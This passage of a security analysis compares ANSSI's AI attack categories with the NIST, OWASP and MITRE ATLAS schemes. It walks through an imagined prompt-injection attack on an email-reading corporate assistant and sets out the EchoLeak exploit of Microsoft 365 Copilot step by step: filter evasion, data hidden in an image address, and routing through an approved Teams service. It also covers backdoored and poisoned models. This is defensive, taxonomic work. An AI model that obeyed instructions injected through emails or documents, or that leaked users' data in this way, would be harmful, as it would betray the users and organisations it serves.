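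Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search internal documents and read and send email. An attacker emails an employee in the finance department and hides instructions in the message that tell the assistant to find the files on a planned acquisition and send them to an outside address. The employee then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email.

The filter recommended in R25 is the first measure that could stop the attack, but only if it examines the emails as well as the employee's question. R25 mentions only "malicious user queries", and this user's query is harmless. If the filter misses the instructions, the assistant searches for the files, and access rights under R8 limit what it can find. In its advice on R35, Campus Cyber suggests passing the user's rights to the AI system, restricting its service account, or combining the two. An employee who can't open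 the acquisition files then can't leak them through the assistant, but this employee works in finance and may well have access.

The assistant then tries to send the email. ANSSI's examples of critical actions do not include sending email, so R9 applies only if the company decides that this action is critical. R27 clearly applies, because an email from outside triggered the action. If the assistant has to show the employee the complete message and its recipient before sending it, the employee has a good chance of noticing the theft. A vague request for permission would be much less useful, since people get used to clicking "yes". An output filter might also recognise the name of the acquisition project. If all these measures fail, the company can use the logs kept under R29 to identify which email contained the instructions and which files left the company.

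The same approval step helps if the company bought a model with a backdoor that makes it send out files, because the email needs approval whatever caused the model to draft it. It does not help if an attacker plants a document with a false bank account number for a supplier, because the assistant then gives a wrong answer that looks normal. R4 reduces that risk if the company vets the sources that feed the database. R9 keeps the assistant from making the payment itself, but the person who makes it may trust the false number.

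Other measures have to be in place before any attack. R18 rules out fine-tuning the model on the company's salary records, because any employee might then extract them with the right question. R28 makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the assistant to reach the payroll system. Under R15, staff can still find documents with an ordinary search tool if malicious queries overload the assistant.

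### Assistants that become agents

The assistant in this example picks its own documents and sends messages, so it is arguably already an agent. Campus Cyber covers all 35 recommendations and states that its guide does not deal with agents, but two entries touch on them. Under R2, it tells organisations to consider wrong answers that trigger automatic actions in an agentic system. Under R35, it advises treating generative AI systems as privileged users. When a user's request leads one AI system to call another, the first should pass on the user's access token, and the user's rights should determine what both systems may do.

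In August 2025, ANSSI and the BSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust: Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*. Zero trust means that no user or component is trusted by default, even inside the organisation's own network. A catalogue entry by Universidad de los Andes, in Colombia, lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation; input and output restrictions; sandboxing (running the system in a closed-off environment); monitoring, reporting and controlling; threat intelligence (tracking new attacks and attackers); and awareness. Most of these have counterparts in the 2024 guide, but the guide has no separate recommendation on threat intelligence.

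The two agencies also recommend limiting the access rights of LLM systems and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. Summarising the paper for the BSI in a November 2025 presentation, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, Kühn (2025) said that blind trust in an LLM's output is dangerous and that fully autonomous operation without human oversight is inadvisable. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, a group of cybersecurity agencies went further in 2026. They advised against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and said that agents should ideally be used only for low-risk tasks. An assistant that can read acquisition files and email outsiders has too much access by that standard.

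## How does the scheme compare with those of NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS?

A security team using ANSSI's guide will probably also come across three other schemes, which divide the subject differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks, as ANSSI does. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks of an application, including some that involve no attacker. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues the steps attackers take.

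### NIST's taxonomy

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in March 2025. It is meant for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and NIST wants it to give later standards a common language. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They treat predictive AI, such as the image classifiers in LINC's examples, separately from generative AI. Their index for generative AI has five groups:

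| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Availability violations | Data poisoning; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity violations | The same three, plus backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning and misaligned outputs |
| Privacy compromises | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; prompt extraction; leaks from user interactions; training data attacks; data extraction; compromise of connected resources |
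| Misuse violations | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain attacks | Model poisoning |

The first four groups are goals, and an attack appears under every goal it can serve, so prompt injection appears under all four. A malicious query that steals data falls into two of ANSSI's categories, but in NIST's scheme it has a technique (prompt injection) and a goal (privacy compromise). NIST's scheme isn't fully consistent either, since a supply chain attack is a way into a system rather than a goal. NIST's index lists model extraction, which ANSSI counts as exfiltration, only under predictive AI. NIST's web page for the report has carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins. NIST plans to correct the error in a later revision.

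Of the attackers' goals, ANSSI's categories cover misuse least well. NIST's 2023 edition called it abuse, which Hub France IA summarises as exploiting a model for unintended malicious purposes, such as generating inappropriate content. If a user jailbreaks a public chatbot to get instructions for building a bomb, the service keeps running, no data leak, and the people in danger have no connection to the company. ANSSI's definition of manipulation covers the method, because the user sends a malicious query, but it does not cover the purpose. Listing misuse as a separate goal is useful to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but matters much less for an assistant that only employees use.

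### OWASP's ranked list

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, for developers, software architects and security teams. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (the model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a bad output can cause damage)
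4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone clone the model)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of text that users are not supposed to see, such as the developer's instructions)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in RAG systems and the databases they search)
10. Improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without enough checks)

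According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the ten categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, but eight have changed position. OWASP also widened "system prompt leakage" into hidden context exposure.

A community vote counts for 75% of OWASP's ranking and a collection of 7,714 incidents for 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, which adds that no earlier edition used incident data. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible but difficult to test, so the first-place ranking is best read as expert opinion.

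Excessive agency has stronger support. In OWASP (2026)'s announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. Misinformation is also among the top risks by number of incidents. ANSSI would treat most such cases as safety failures rather than attacks.

OWASP has had a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications since December 2025. It covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents.

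### MITRE's knowledge base

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is organised into tactics and techniques, like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Its case studies describe how attackers or researchers combined techniques against a particular system. Its main readers are defenders who monitor systems, investigate incidents or test security by attacking their own organisation.

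The ATLAS release of 27 May 2026 (version 2026.05) had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. Including sub-techniques, there were about 170 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, so the number of techniques grew by about half in eight months. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) reports that much of the recent work concerned LLMs and agents, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The current figures are therefore probably higher.

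Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, credential access and lateral movement (spreading from one system to others). The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access ranges from querying a public service to holding the model's parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in model or building a backdoor.

One case study shows the advantage of recording an attack as a sequence. In 2020, Microsoft's security testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In ANSSI's terms this is exfiltration and manipulation, but those labels don't show that the exfiltration made the manipulation possible.

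### How the categories match

OWASP maps its list to NIST, ATLAS and other frameworks, but does not name ANSSI's guide among them. The matches below come from comparing the definitions, and some are approximate.

| ANSSI | NIST (generative AI) | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Prompt injection that violates integrity or availability; misuse, by method only | Prompt injection; unbounded consumption, where it disrupts the service | Prompt injection and jailbreak techniques; Impact |
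| Infection | Data, backdoor, targeted and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning; part of supply chain risks | Poisoned datasets and backdoored models, under Persistence and AI Attack Staging |
| Exfiltration | Privacy compromises | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure; model cloning, under unbounded consumption | LLM Data Leakage; Exfiltration |
| No counterpart | Misuse as a goal | Excessive agency; improper output handling; misinformation | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Command and Control |

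ANSSI's exfiltration category closely matches MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, which MITRE defines as using prompts to make an LLM reveal sensitive information from its training data, connected sources or other users. ATLAS uses the word "exfiltration" more narrowly, for the stage at which stolen information leaves the system.

Excessive agency and improper output handling have no counterpart among ANSSI's categories because they are weaknesses in an application, whereas the categories describe attacks. ANSSI addresses both by recommending limits on automatic actions and filters on outputs. A team that took its checklist from the three category names would miss both weaknesses. The ATLAS tactics in the last row are mostly ordinary hacking, which ANSSI leaves to general IT security.

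OWASP's entry for vector and embedding weaknesses has no row of its own because it spans ANSSI's categories. False documents planted in a RAG database fit most naturally under that entry, since none of ANSSI's definitions covers them well.

### EchoLeak under the four schemes

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files, by sending the user a single email. They reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack from public reports, but they did not reproduce it.

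The attacker words the email as a request to its human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts doesn't flag it. Later, the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the hidden instructions to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.

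The employee's chat window loads the image automatically, without the employee having to click on anything, and the request for the image carries the data with it. The window accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list.

This attack is exfiltration under ANSSI's scheme if an employee's files and messages count as user data, and it is also manipulation if "query" includes an email that the system reads. Under NIST's scheme, it is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. Both schemes classify the attack as a whole, while OWASP's and MITRE's can also describe its steps. Reddy and Gujral matched the steps to OWASP's 2023 list, and the table gives the equivalent 2026 names. The ATLAS column is based on definitions from MITRE and CyberDefenders.

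| Step | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the filter for injected prompts | Prompt injection | Defense Evasion |
| Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material | Excessive agency | Collection |
| Copilot puts the data into an image address | Improper output handling; sensitive information disclosure | LLM Response Rendering |
| The chat window requests the image through Teams | Improper output handling; sensitive information disclosure | LLM Response Rendering; Exfiltration |
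| Copilot follows an instruction not to mention the email | Improper output handling | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |

The third and fourth steps fit ATLAS almost exactly. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* describes an image that the user's software loads without a click, sending private data to the attacker in the request. The last match is looser, because *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers making an answer look trustworthy, while here Copilot only leaves out a source.

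ANSSI's labels let a manager quickly see what kind of problem this is, but they could also mislead. Someone who read "manipulation" might turn to ANSSI's limits on automatic actions, such as a rule that a person must approve outgoing emails. That rule would not have stopped this leak, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the chat window contacted the attacker's server.

NIST's scheme also records the attacker's access. In this case the attacker could only send an email and had no account or way to query Copilot, so stricter logins would not have helped.

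OWASP's list covers the weaknesses that Microsoft had to fix. Its ranking is less helpful here, because a team working down the list would reach improper output handling last, even though stricter handling of links and images could have stopped the leak. OWASP's advice on prompt injection partly makes up for this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells developers to assume that malicious instructions will eventually get through and to restrict what the model's outputs can reach.

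ATLAS is the most useful of the four for monitoring, because it gives investigators specific events to look for, such as an image request with an unusually long address.

### The names in French practice

In their joint risk analysis of February 2025, ANSSI and its foreign partners changed both the names and the definitions of the categories. They present poisoning, extraction and evasion as the usual grouping, although they list the 2024 guide among their references.

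ANSSI defines poisoning as altering the training data or the model's parameters, and no longer ties it to the training phase. Any purchased model with a backdoor therefore counts as poisoned. Extraction means recovering confidential data after training. ANSSI's examples are parameters, configuration and training data, and no longer include user data, which it named in 2024. Evasion means altering input data to change how the system works. This could include indirect prompt injection, but ANSSI discusses that separately, as a risk of connecting AI systems to other systems.

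The January 2026 white paper by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA draws on ANSSI, NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. It uses NIST's 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition was already out. Its summary of ANSSI's guide lists the 35 recommendations but doesn't mention the three categories of attack. Hub France IA classifies attacks first by lifecycle phase, so that practitioners can quickly find the threats that matter at their stage of a project. It also matches attacks to ATLAS tactics to show what attackers want and where they might get in.

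The white paper's main groups of attacks are poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker studies a model's answers to learn about the model or its data, so this group roughly matches ANSSI's exfiltration. Hub France IA records the phase separately, so its groups don't have to specify it, whereas ANSSI's definition of infection does. The boundaries are still debatable. Hub France IA describes prompt injection as a poisoning of the prompt, but a reader of ANSSI's guide would probably call it manipulation.

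Hub France IA also gives each attack two scores, which ANSSI's categories don't provide. The first is the average of the attack's impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The second measures how easy the attack is, averaging ratings for the time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access it requires.

Averaging the scores can understate a serious impact. If EchoLeak scores 3 for confidentiality and 1 for each of the other three criteria, its impact is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, or medium. If the other three are marked "not applicable", they drop out of the average and the impact is 3. Hub France IA tells organisations to adapt the scores to their own situation, which is sensible, since a bank is unlikely to regard a leak of its clients' files as a medium problem.

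### Short and detailed schemes

A manager can learn ANSSI's three categories in a few minutes, and each relates to familiar security goals. Exfiltration threatens confidentiality, infection threatens integrity, and manipulation threatens integrity or availability. The match is imperfect, since a manipulated assistant can also leak secrets, but people who know IT security can use it to start asking useful questions.

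A short scheme also needs less upkeep. OWASP moved eight of its ten risks in a single edition, and MITRE adds techniques almost every month. A training course built on ANSSI's three categories would not have needed updating for either. The 2025 risk analysis and the 2026 white paper also use three broad groups each, which suggests that three is a convenient number, although there are no agreed names for the groups.

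Detailed schemes are better for choosing a defence, because attacks in the same broad category can need unrelated remedies. Membership inference and EchoLeak are both exfiltration, but hiding a model's confidence scores hinders only the first, and restricting which images a chat window may load hinders only the second.

Detail also matters when organisations warn each other. A company that hears of an "exfiltration attack" on a competitor's assistant doesn't know what to check. If the warning cites AML.T0077, MITRE's number for LLM Response Rendering, the company can test the same day whether its own assistant loads images from outside addresses.
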